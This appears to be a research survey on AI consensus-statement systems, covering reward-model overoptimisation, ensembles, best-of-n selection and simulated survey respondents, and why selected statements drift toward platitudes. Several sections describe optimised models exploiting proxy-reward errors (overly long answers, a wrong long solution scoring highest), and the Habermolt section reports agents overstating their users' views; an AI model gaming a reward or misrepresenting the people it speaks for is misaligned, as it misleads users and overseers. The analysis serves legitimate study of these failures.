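The design comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their judge had 6 billion parameters and their predictors had between 3 million and 3 billion. The judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the researchers kept back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They measured the amount of search by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and found that two simple curves fitted the gain in true score:

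best-of-n selection: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the predictor. Roughly, a describes how fast the true score rises and b how fast overoptimisation cancels the gains.

Setting the slope to zero shows where the true score peaks. For best-of-n selection, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the score falls back to the base model's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the score falls back to the base model's level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n selection. The peak is then at 4 nats, or about 147 drafts, where the gain is one standard deviation of the true scores. The gain would disappear at 16 nats, or about 24 million drafts. A designer who used 1,000 drafts would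 lose part of the gain but still do better than with a single draft.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it predicted the results well when they then tested it with up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve probably fails very close to the base model, where its slope is infinite.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest predicted score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a predicted score of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a muddled description of a tornado, with a predicted score of 0.90 and a true score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its true score was 0.55. The judge therefore scored the pothole higher than the sponge, although most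 people would not.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures the gap between the predictor and the judge, but not the gap between the judge's labels and what people actually want. A consensus system has a gap like the second one if people sincerely endorse a statement that doesn't answer their question.

### Why more search can do harm

As Kwa and colleagues' result for light-tailed errors implies, random error alone need not make the true score fall. Suppose that the predicted score is the true score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. If a selected draft's predicted score is some amount above average, its expected true score is above average by

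that amount × (variance of true scores) / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, however hard the system searches.

The true score falls only if the predictor's errors are heavy-tailed or depend on what the answers are like. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that search finds answers unlike those in the predictor's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in training, the predictor may keep giving higher scores to longer answers. Selection then favours answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. They had seen this problem in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

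Larger predictors delayed the decline. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, predictors of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved the predictors, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. This suggests that money for a consensus system is better spent on new ratings than on longer training with the old ones.

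The size of the writer mattered less. The true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter writer as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, though the larger writer gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with.

### Comparing best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to produce the same gain or the same damage. Best-of-n selection stays close to the base model, but each step of reinforcement learning starts from the previous step's writer. Without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and some of it had nothing to do with the score.

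KL divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the predicted score, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A study of generality should also compare them by predicted score. At 5 nats, a writer trained by reinforcement learning might look less prone to platitudes than best-of-n selection only because it had optimised the score less.

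The KL penalty protected the true score in these experiments only by stopping the writer earlier. At any given divergence, writers trained with and without the penalty had about the same true score. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Collecting fresh ratings during training might help more. The researchers' curve implies that retraining the predictor k times at equal intervals would produce an extra gain of b × d × log k. This gain is calculated, not measured, and it assumes that a and b stay the same each time. Bakker and colleagues' second round of ratings was a small-scale version of this approach.

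### A limit set by the number of ratings

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their theory imagines a large collection of possible answers whose true scores are independent and normally distributed. Only some of the answers are relevant to any given prompt. A judge compares pairs of answers before anyone knows what the prompt will be. Whatever method the system uses to learn from these comparisons, its average gain in true score cannot exceed

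σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

- σ is the standard deviation of the true scores.
- K is the KL divergence from the base model, in nats.
- M is the number of comparisons in the training data.
- p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt.

The smaller of the two terms in the braces limits the gain. When search is light, that term is K, and the gain can grow with the square root of the KL divergence. Once search is heavy enough that K exceeds the data term, log(1 + 2pM), the data term sets the limit, and more search does not change it.

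The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways. The base model chooses without knowing the true scores, so its average gain is zero. A standard inequality limits how much the average of any quantity can rise when the choice moves K nats away from this starting point. For normally distributed scores, the inequality gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

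The data term comes from counting the answers that the judge has compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so choosing one of them brings no average gain. At best, the system finds the best relevant answer that the judge has compared. The best of 2pM normal scores averages at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean. The 1 in the formula allows for choosing an answer outside the comparisons.

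Suppose one answer in a thousand is relevant, so p = 0.001. The table shows the data term for different numbers of comparisons, and how many drafts best-of-n selection needs to reach the same KL divergence, calculated by the usual formula.

| Comparisons (M) | Data term (nats) | Ceiling on the true gain | Drafts needed to reach the data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 1.48σ | 7 |
| 10,000 | 3.04 | 2.47σ | 56 |
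| 100,000 | 5.30 | 3.26σ | 545 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.60 | 3.90σ | 5,400 |

With 10,000 comparisons, the ceiling on the true gain stops rising at about 56 drafts. A system that drew 5,000 drafts would have the same ceiling, although its predicted scores would be higher. Making use of about 560 drafts would take roughly 100,000 comparisons and would raise the ceiling by only about a third.

The ceiling is also loose. In the 10,000-comparison example, only about 20 of the compared answers are relevant, and the best of 20 normal scores averages just 1.87σ above the mean. The theory also doesn't guarantee that a system will get close to the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues prove that a matching gain is possible only when p√(2M) is at least 4, and here it is 0.14. With p = 0.001, the guarantee would require 8 million comparisons.

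DeepMind's 2022 predictor learned from 10,434 pairs, close to the second row of the table. Its p is unknown, but choosing among sixteen drafts would exceed the data term only if p were below about one in 4,000. Choosing among the Habermas Machine's 64 drafts would slightly exceed the table's 3.04 nats if the predictor, rather than the group, made the final choice.

### Testing the limit with up to 300,000 comparisons

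Aouad and colleagues tested their formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and had a language model write 600 answers to each. The judge compared these in 300 pairs per prompt, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons for training predictors with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers then had the language model write 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and calculated the true score of the answer the predictor ranked highest among n answers, for values of n up to 8,192.

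For each predictor, they recorded the highest true gain at any n. The theory suggests that this gain should rise in a straight line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest predictor, that line explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a line based on √M and 57.1% for one based on M. More comparisons therefore kept increasing the gain, but by less and less.

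The exact formula is less certain than these figures suggest. Log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest predictor, and it did slightly better than √(log M) when noise was added to the judge's choices. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because both change slowly and almost in proportion over this range. But for the two larger predictors without noise, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

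The main result also held when the researchers reweighted the answers exponentially, as an ideal writer trained with a KL penalty would. It held with a slightly looser fit when random noise reversed about a third of the judge's choices. The researchers did not train a writer by reinforcement learning, and they name this and human ratings as the next things to test.

The experiment supports the form of the formula better than the explanation behind it. The theory assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the training data. The test prompts were all new, so the training data contained none of the answers the predictors judged, and the theory, taken literally, would allow no gain. The predictors did better than that because they learned features of good answers that carried over to new prompts. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a simplified measure of this carry-over,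 but they did not measure it.

They also increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the benefit may have come from a wider variety of prompts rather than from more comparisons. For a consensus system, the equivalent of adding prompts would be collecting ratings on more political questions. Designers can't tell from this experiment whether more ratings on the same questions would help as much.

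The formula limits the true gain but doesn't predict that the true score will fall. In the theory, the best predictor gives each answer its expected true score given the comparisons. The average predicted score of the answers a system chooses then equals their average true score, however hard it searches, so search never does harm. Such a predictor would give the same average score to every answer that the comparisons provide no information about. Search does harm when a predictor gives high scores to unfamiliar answers without good evidence.

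### What excess search would do to generality

Once search goes beyond what the ratings can support, any further rise in the predicted score comes from the predictor's errors. The selected drafts then increasingly have whatever features the predictor overrates, so they become more general only if it overrates generality.

The exponential formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that people like general and specific drafts equally, that a fifth of the base model's drafts are general, and that the predicted scores for each kind are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the share of general statements for three predictors, where λ is again the amount of search.

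| Predictor | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates general drafts by 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 65% |
| Has the same errors for both kinds | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Overrates specific drafts by 0.5 | 20% | 8% | 3% |

People's actual preferences are the same in all three rows, so the predictor's bias causes the whole change.

None of the experiments with a known true score measured generality. Their examples suggest that predictors for chat assistants often overrate length and detail. In an example from *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a reward model scored 1,000 answers to a question about how much laundry three people do, and the highest score went to a long step-by-step solution that reached the wrong result. A consensus system with this bias would favour statements full of official-looking detail rather than platitudes. But endorsement predictors are trained on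 people's agreement with political statements, so their errors may be quite different.

The same design could measure the effect directly. Researchers could use a large endorsement predictor in place of the group and train a smaller one on its ratings. They would then use each model to select statements from the same sets of drafts, and have human coders score how specific the winners were. If the large model's choices became more general as n increased, the cause would be the preferences it represents, whereas a shift in only the small model's choices would come from that model's errors. The large model would also make errors, so the researchers would still need to check some results with real groups.

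### Using several predictors

One way to reduce overoptimisation is to train several predictors and distrust answers on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five predictors on the same data, with different random starting points and data orderings. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The lowest score is the lowest of five predictions for one answer, not the lowest of several people's scores as in the egalitarian rule.

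The researchers tested best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. Averaging still led to overoptimisation, but the two more cautious methods did not. With mislabelled data, the final true score was up to about 75% higher than with a single predictor. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single predictor needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the true score.

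Several predictors cannot correct an error that they all share. Suppose that a group's actual ratings would average 4.5 for a 20 mph limit outside the school, 4 for a draft containing an invented accident figure, and 4 for the safe-roads draft. Five predictors give these scores:

| Draft | Five predicted scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph outside the school | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
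| Invented accident figure | 7, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Roads should be safe | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average ranks the invented figure above the school draft because one predictor badly overrates the invented figure. Using the lowest score instead corrects this mistake. But all five predictors overrate the safe-roads draft by a point, so it wins under either method. Predictors trained on the same ratings are likely to share such errors, especially if the raters tended to be generous towards platitudes.

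The more recent *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) proposes a way to calibrate how much weight each predictor gets, and reports that this makes selection more robust without losing performance. Reweighting could reduce the influence of a single biased predictor, but it would not help if every predictor had the same bias.

### Penalising unfamiliar drafts

Yu and colleagues use a single predictor but lower its score for unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network reproduces an answer's features badly, the answer is probably unlike those it was trained on, so the system subtracts a penalty proportional to the error. The researchers tested this with up to 512 answers per question on three sets of reasoning problems, where the true score was whether the answer was correct. The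 table shows the highest accuracy at any number of answers and then the accuracy at 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

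The penalty raised the peak and greatly reduced the later decline. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy on GSM8K improved monotonically, but their figures show a fall of 1.5 points from the peak. On the two harder sets, the system did best when it chose the most familiar answer without using the reward model.

In a consensus system, this method could itself make statements more general. Platitudes are common in almost any political discussion, while a specific compromise that suits five particular people may be unusual, so a penalty for unfamiliarity could remove the compromise and keep the platitude. This depends on what the network learns to treat as typical, so designers would need to compare the average penalty for general and specific drafts before using the method.

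### Searching less aggressively

A system can also limit how strongly it favours the top score. In soft best-of-n selection, it draws n drafts and chooses one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × predicted score). A large λ almost always selects the top draft, and λ = 0 selects any draft with equal probability. Aminian and colleagues tested this with a strong and a weak reward model, using another language model as the true judge. With the weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n selection got worse at large n, and the soft version reduced the damage. But if the predictor is accurate, their theory favours ordinary best-of-n selection, because choosing at random only makes the system reject better drafts.

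Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyse an even simpler method, which draws many drafts, keeps a fixed top fraction, and picks one of those at random. Choosing among the best 100 of 1,600 drafts is almost equivalent to choosing among the best 1,000 of 16,000, so extra drafts do no harm. As the number of drafts grows, the method approaches a limit in which no draft is more than sixteen times as likely as it was under the base model, so the KL divergence is at most log 16, or about 2.77 nats.

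They prove that this keeps the true win rate (how often the chosen answer beats a fresh one from the base model) from falling as the number of drafts grows. They also prove that ordinary best-of-n selection is close to optimal by the same measure if the designer chooses n well. The new method's main advantage is therefore that drawing too many drafts no longer lowers the win rate. But the designer still has to choose the fraction, which requires some idea of how far to trust the predictor.

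### When people prefer the general statement

These methods all aim to close the gap between predicted and true scores, or to stop the search before the gap grows too wide. If people actually prefer the general statement, its higher predicted score is accurate, so there is no error for these methods to correct.

More accurate prediction may then increase the drift. In the worked calculation with five residents, random errors in 20% of the predicted verdicts lowered the cap on general statements from 71% to 54%. If the system instead predicts each resident's verdict by majority vote among five such predictors with independent errors, the error rate falls to about 6% and the cap rises to 67%. The system gets better at finding statements that everybody accepts, and most of those are general in this example.

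Limiting the search can make statements less general, but it also makes them less likely to be accepted by everyone. When a system with a perfect predictor draws many drafts and picks one at random from the top sixteenth, all five residents always accept the statement, because 14% of all drafts are acceptable to them. Of the statements picked this way, 71% are general. If the system picks from the top quarter instead, 45% are general, but all five residents accept only 56%.

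## Predicted raters in place of real ones: what the predictor gets wrong

The design of an endorsement predictor partly determines which drafts it overrates. Designers can train a model on particular people's past ratings, or they can prompt a general-purpose language model to answer as a given person would, making it a simulated respondent. Systems that choose statements for a group now use both kinds of predictor in place of real raters.

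### Approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, supplies millions of past ratings. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that 91% of the posts with at least one proposed note have none with enough support from a diverse set of users to be shown.

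Community Notes does not simply average the ratings. It fits a model that treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall level + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The model estimates all of these numbers from the pattern of ratings. Raters who tend to disagree with each other get viewpoints with opposite signs. The slant accounts for any approval that comes mainly from one side, and the note's score is the approval that remains. A note counts as helpful if its score is above 0.4.

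Suppose ten equally lenient raters judge two notes, and the overall level is 0.3. Eight raters have a viewpoint of +1 and two have a viewpoint of −1.

| | Average from the eight | Average from the two | Average from all ten | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Note A has the higher average, but only note B passes. In this simple case, the two sides have equal weight however many raters each has. Such rules rest on the assumption that a statement represents a group if otherwise dissimilar people endorse it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) call this the bridging hypothesis in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*.

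A bridging rule should favour general statements when specific ones please one camp and annoy the other, as with the drivers and cyclists in the worked calculation. The rule matters less when objections have nothing to do with viewpoint. If a fifth of the raters on each side dislike a detail, the note loses some of its score, but no more than under a plain average.

### Choosing from a hundred drafts

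De and colleagues built a system that merges several unsuccessful notes into one "Supernote". For each post, GPT-4o-mini writes 100 drafts from different selections and orderings of the existing notes. The system discards drafts that are argumentative or speculative, exceed 280 characters or contain links not in the original notes. It then samples a jury from the Community Notes raters and predicts each juror's rating of each remaining draft. It combines these predictions into a score for each draft using the Community Notes rule, and selects the draft with the highest score.

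The predictor is a neural network trained on ratings from a set of 2.1 million. It receives the text of the post and the draft in numerical form, but the only information it receives about each juror is their leniency and viewpoint. When the researchers tested whole juries on existing notes, the jury's favourite matched the real raters' favourite on 70% of posts, about twice as often as guessing would. On posts with more than three notes, this fell to 49%.

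The predictor gives a probability for each of the three possible ratings, and the system draws each juror's rating at random according to these probabilities. When the researchers used the most likely rating instead, the juries became too favourable, and the average error in the notes' scores rose from 0.09 to 0.16. A juror with a 60% chance of finding a note helpful always voted "helpful", so the jury could look unanimous when real raters would have been split.

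The researchers tested Supernotes by showing notes on 100 posts to 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. A follow-up with 20 people and 40 posts isolated the effect of selection by comparing the Supernote with a randomly chosen draft by the same writer. Participants preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time, a real but modest effect. If everyone had the same taste and the predictor were perfect, the best of 100 drafts would beat a random one about 99% of the time.

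The predictions were also too optimistic. The researchers used only posts whose Supernote had a predicted score above 0.4, but the participants' ratings produced an average score of only 0.32. Selecting drafts by predicted score favours overrated ones, and the threshold adds to the effect. Some of the shortfall may have other causes. The participants were not regular Community Notes raters, and each note received only about five ratings. Models of this kind often pull scores based on so few ratings towards zero.

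### Does a checkable claim leave less room for generality?

Community Notes asks raters whether a note is helpful, not whether they agree with it, and they can mark it as irrelevant or as missing the key points. A predictor trained on their ratings can therefore learn that empty notes score badly. For example, "People should check what politicians promise" would make a poor note, though it is as agreeable as "Roads should be safe for everyone who uses them." DeepMind's predictors learned from agreement ratings, which can be high even when a statement doesn't answer the question.

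The participants' ratings are consistent with this, since they rated Supernotes above the best existing notes for addressing all the key claims in the post and for providing important context. But a Supernote draws on several notes, so it has more material than any one of them even without selection. The comparison with random drafts would have isolated the effect of selection, but in it participants said only which note was more helpful.

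Even a checkable claim can be made somewhat more general. One post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. An existing note said that presidents have no authority to cancel debt and that Biden could not keep the promise. The Supernote said that he could not cancel medical debt "unilaterally" and added that his administration was working to keep such debt off credit reports. This wording leaves open cancelling the debt through Congress, and it drops the prediction that Biden could not keep his promise. The Supernote is more accurate and draws on more information, but it rules out less. The writer was instructed to be neutral, which could have produced these changes without any selection.

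Designers of systems that write political statements could ask raters whether a statement helps settle the question, and train the predictor on those answers as well as on agreement.

### Objections that a short opinion does not mention

On political questions, people are more likely to have objections that they haven't written down. A resident may write 65 words about children's safety without mentioning that she drives a bus. A predictor given only this opinion cannot predict her objection to speed humps on the bus route. Whether such missing information pushes statements towards generality depends on what the predictor outputs in its absence.

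In the worked calculation, each of the five residents accepts 87% of general drafts and 55% of specific ones. Suppose the predictor has the correct rates but cannot tell which specific drafts a given resident would reject. If it reports the rates as probabilities, the system picks the draft with the best chance of being accepted by all five. If it reports only each resident's most likely verdict, every draft is predicted to be accepted, so the system picks at random. The table compares the results of both methods with those of a perfect predictor when there are sixteen drafts.

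| What the predictor reports | Chosen statement is general | All five actually accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Each resident's true verdict | 66% | 91% |
| The chance that a resident accepts this kind of draft | 97% | 49% |
| The most likely verdict | 20% | 14% |

A predictor whose predictions reflect its uncertainty makes the statements much more general, because it can tell that a platitude is safe but not which specific compromise would suit these five people. A predictor that counts silence as agreement rates specific statements as safe as general ones, and most of the statements it selects then fail to win the real group's agreement. The result would reverse if residents accepted only 45% of specific drafts, because the most likely verdict on a specific draft would be rejection and the system would pick a general one whenever it was available.

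These directions follow from the arithmetic, and nobody appears to have measured them in a consensus system. But researchers have measured which kind of predictor a simulated respondent resembles.

### Simulated people are too typical

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, simulated 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They gave each person's attributes, such as country and personal values, to two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and asked each model 15 attitude questions that the person had already answered.

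The simulated answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone with that profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. A designer cannot recover the missing disagreement by running each simulated respondent several times, because the variation between repeated answers was only 12% of the variation that the profile leaves unexplained among real people.

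Giving the model more information about each person helps only a little. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to over 500 earlier questions, then compared this "digital twin" with the participant on 164 new outcomes. The average correlation between their answers was about 0.20, and the twins' answers varied less than the participants' on 154 of the outcomes. On one measure of accuracy, random answers scored 0.629, simulations that used only demographic facts scored 0.746, and the twins scored 0.748. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025), adding interviews increased the variation in simulated answers, but it stayed well below the human level.

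*Beyond Averages* (2026), which tested models on shopping surveys, also found that models tend to predict one typical response rather than the range of responses people give. A simulated respondent that gives one answer is therefore close to the case in the table's last row. If most people with a resident's profile would accept a 20 mph limit, the simulated resident probably will too, and the system will miss the minority who object.

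Designers can reduce the problem by asking the predictor for a probability for each possible answer instead of a single answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested both methods on four models, and the probabilities reproduced the spread of opinion in the US General Social Survey much better. This resembles the correction in Supernotes and should have the same side effect as the table's second row, because platitudes become the safer choice once the predictions include a chance that some residents will object to any given detail.

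### Too little disagreement within groups, too much between them

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that samples simulated by language models vary too little and either flatten or caricature groups of people. A model can make both errors at once, for example by making people within the left and within the right sound alike while exaggerating the distance between the two groups.

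Chen and colleagues found that political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. The models also made the gaps between demographic groups two to four times too large, and newer and larger models were no better. Suchecki and Florès found that a person's profile accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in simulated answers as in real ones. Their figures imply that the total variation in Gemini's answers was nearly 90% of that in people's, so a designer who checked only the overall spread might miss the problem.

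The effect on generality should depend on who is in the group. Suppose 65% of left-leaning and 45% of right-leaning residents would accept a specific draft, and a model triples this gap by predicting 85% and 25%. Both sides accept 87% of general drafts, which the model predicts correctly. The table shows the share of general statements under heavy search when all five members must accept and, as before, a fifth of the drafts are general.

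| Group | General share with correct predictions | General share with the exaggerated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two left-leaning, three right-leaning | 76% | 92% |
| Five left-leaning | 52% | 22% |

In the mixed group, the model exaggerates conflict, so nearly every specific draft looks unacceptable to someone and general statements are more likely to be chosen. In the left-leaning group, it underestimates real disagreement, so specific drafts look safe. The exaggerated gaps were measured, but their effect on consensus statements is inferred.

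### Do simulated people agree with whatever they read?

Some of Prothro and Grigg's respondents may have agreed with statements out of habit. The evidence does not support the idea that language models do this even more, although they often flatter their users. Earlier tests summarised in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that models lack human-like response biases, including this one. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, considered the earlier evidence on agreement too thin and analysed answers to more than 37,975 question variations. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the models leaned towards "no" in English. In its own tests, some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no".

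These were mostly factual or classification questions, so a model asked to play a resident might behave differently. Even a strong tendency to agree would not necessarily favour platitudes. In the worked calculation, wrong acceptances helped specific drafts more than general ones. If the tendency adds the same amount to every draft's graded score, the same draft still wins.

### Errors that all the predicted people share

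A system that predicts each person separately may still make the same mistake about everybody, because one model produces all the predictions. If the errors were independent and each was about one point, the average for five people would be off by about 0.45 points and the average for 100 people by 0.1. If half of the error variance is shared across people, the averages are off by about 0.77 and 0.71 points, so adding more people barely helps.

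Shared errors also do more damage when everyone must accept. Suppose the predictor turns a tenth of true rejections into acceptances. If it does so independently for each of the five residents, the general share under heavy search falls from 71% to 64%, and all five actually accept 84% of the chosen statements. If the errors are instead shared, so that the predictor picks out a tenth of the drafts and predicts that everyone will accept them, the general share falls to 49%, and all five actually accept 62% of the chosen statements. But if the shared errors occur only with general drafts, the general share rises slightly, from 71% to 73%.

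Simulated survey answers can share large errors. Peng and colleagues' twins were off by 0.35 standard deviations on average. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), the average simulated answer to 27 questions differed from the real average by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the error was nearly twice as large for immigration as for moral attitudes. Errors that differ this much between questions may also differ between drafts.

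Several findings suggest which drafts a predictor would overrate. Peng and colleagues' twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and they seemed more likely to give socially desirable answers, so they might overrate "Roads should be safe for everyone." In the interview study, models gave even higher average ratings than people did to questionnaire items that people rated highly, and even lower ones to items that people rated low. If the same holds for drafts, a predictor would overrate a popular principle and underrate an unpopular detail.

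*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) found that three recent models did not always predict missing survey answers better than simple measures of how similar the questions are in meaning. If a predictor relies on such similarity, a draft that repeats everyone's themes will score well with everyone, whether or not it settles anything.

*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) compared Republican participants' reactions to reworded news with those of 176 simulated Republicans, each matched to a participant. The rewording made real readers more receptive, but the effect was smaller than the simulation predicted. A system that relied on simulated readers would probably put too much weight on neutral wording, and a specific proposal can be worded as neutrally as a platitude.

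Researchers could measure the direction of the shared error by asking real people and their simulated versions about pairs of statements like Prothro and Grigg's, where one statement gives a principle and the other applies it. If the model overestimates agreement with the principles by more than it does with the applications, selection with that model should favour general statements. Existing surveys may already contain suitable pairs.

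### Habermolt: agents that write and rank for their users

The public website Habermolt relies on predictions of its users' views at almost every step. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how each user's AI agent interviews them and keeps a written memory of their views. The agent can then join discussions while the user is away, writing an opinion on their behalf, sometimes proposing a group statement, and ranking all the proposed statements. The Schulze method picks the winner, as in the Habermas Machine, but from the agents' rankings. When the paper was written, the site had 159 agents and 140 discussions.

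Opinions that agents wrote unattended were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unattended opinions began with the same four words. The agents probably understate how much their users disagree, although only 33 opinions came from interviews, and users who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views. If most agents start from the language model's own default position, a specific statement of that position could win easily, so the result need not be platitudes.

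Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a statement, using the same ten discussions. Two language models rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy), and judged whether each agent's user would prefer it to a baseline statement written in a single attempt.

| Method | Actionability (GPT judge, Claude judge) | Preferred to the baseline (GPT judge, Claude judge) |
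|---|---|---|
| Baseline, single attempt | 1.8, 1.4 | – |
| Single attempt, told to be specific | 3.9, 2.9 | 26%, 87% |
| Habermolt's own procedure | 2.2, 1.5 | 62%, 93% |

Low and colleagues conclude that representing everyone and being actionable are in tension, because a statement that stays close to what every agent shares tends towards generic language. But the two judges disagree sharply about the specific statement, which loses to the baseline about three-quarters of the time with the GPT judge and does almost as well as Habermolt's winners with the Claude judge. No users rated the statements, so how much being specific appears to hurt a statement depends on which model predicts their reactions.

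The statements that won the agents' vote were slightly more actionable than the single-attempt baseline, so ranking by predicted people did not make them emptier. However, the agents were instructed to rank vague statements low, so their rankings reflect specificity as well as predictions of what the user would endorse.

Users can correct what their agents write, and the few corrections so far suggest that agents overstate their users' views. Several users softened absolute claims, for example by changing "always" to "generally" and adding an exception. Others added a position that the agent had left out. The instructions for writing opinions may be partly responsible, since they forbid the agent to use "however" or present both sides. An agent that removes its user's reservations will probably accept strong, specific statements too readily. Only 8 of the 91 users with agents hosted on the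 site had ever revised an opinion, so most agents were voting based on uncorrected views.

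## Reinforcement learning: a writer that learns what every group accepts

Best-of-n selection leaves the model unchanged. A system might draw sixteen drafts about speed limits for one town, keep the best, and then draw sixteen more for the next town from the same base model. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so an adjustment based on one group's predicted scores affects what the model writes for every later group, including groups discussing other questions.

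On a single prompt, the two methods can reach the same limit, as in the pass/fail calculation. They can differ across many prompts because a trained writer uses the same parameters for every prompt.

### A phrase for every group, or a proposal for half of them

Suppose a statement has room for one more sentence. The writer can add a stock sentence, "Any change should be fair to everyone it affects," which raises the predicted score by 0.3 in every group. Or it can propose a 20 mph limit in built-up areas, which raises the score by 1 in half the groups and lowers it by 1 in the rest. The base model writes each sentence half the time.

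Sixteen drafts almost always include both sentences, so best-of-n selection with an accurate predictor selects the proposal for the groups that like it and the phrase for the others. Half of the statements therefore contain the proposal, and the average gain is (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65.

Now suppose reinforcement learning trains a writer that ignores the group's opinions. The phrase earns 0.3 every time, while the proposal's gains and losses cancel out on average. Over 1,000 groups, the phrase would earn 300 points, and the proposal's total would usually be within about 60 points of zero. At β = 0.1, the exponential formula multiplies the odds of the phrase against the proposal by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20. The ideal writer then uses the phrase 95% of the time and gains only 0.29 on average.

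The predictor made no mistakes in this example, and half of the groups preferred the specific proposal to the phrase. The writer's statements became more general because it treated all groups alike.

Training favours whichever sentence scores best on average, so it can also favour a specific one. If 80% of the groups liked the proposal, its average gain would be 0.6, and the writer would use it 95% of the time, even for groups that dislike it.

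General sentences do have one advantage: they fit more questions. "Any change should be fair to everyone it affects" could appear in a statement about speed limits, school meals or inheritance tax, and training would reinforce it each time, but it would reinforce the 20 mph limit only on questions about roads. DeepMind's 2022 system used nearly 3,000 questions, so even a very popular detail would have mattered for only a tiny fraction of them.

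### How reading the opinions helps

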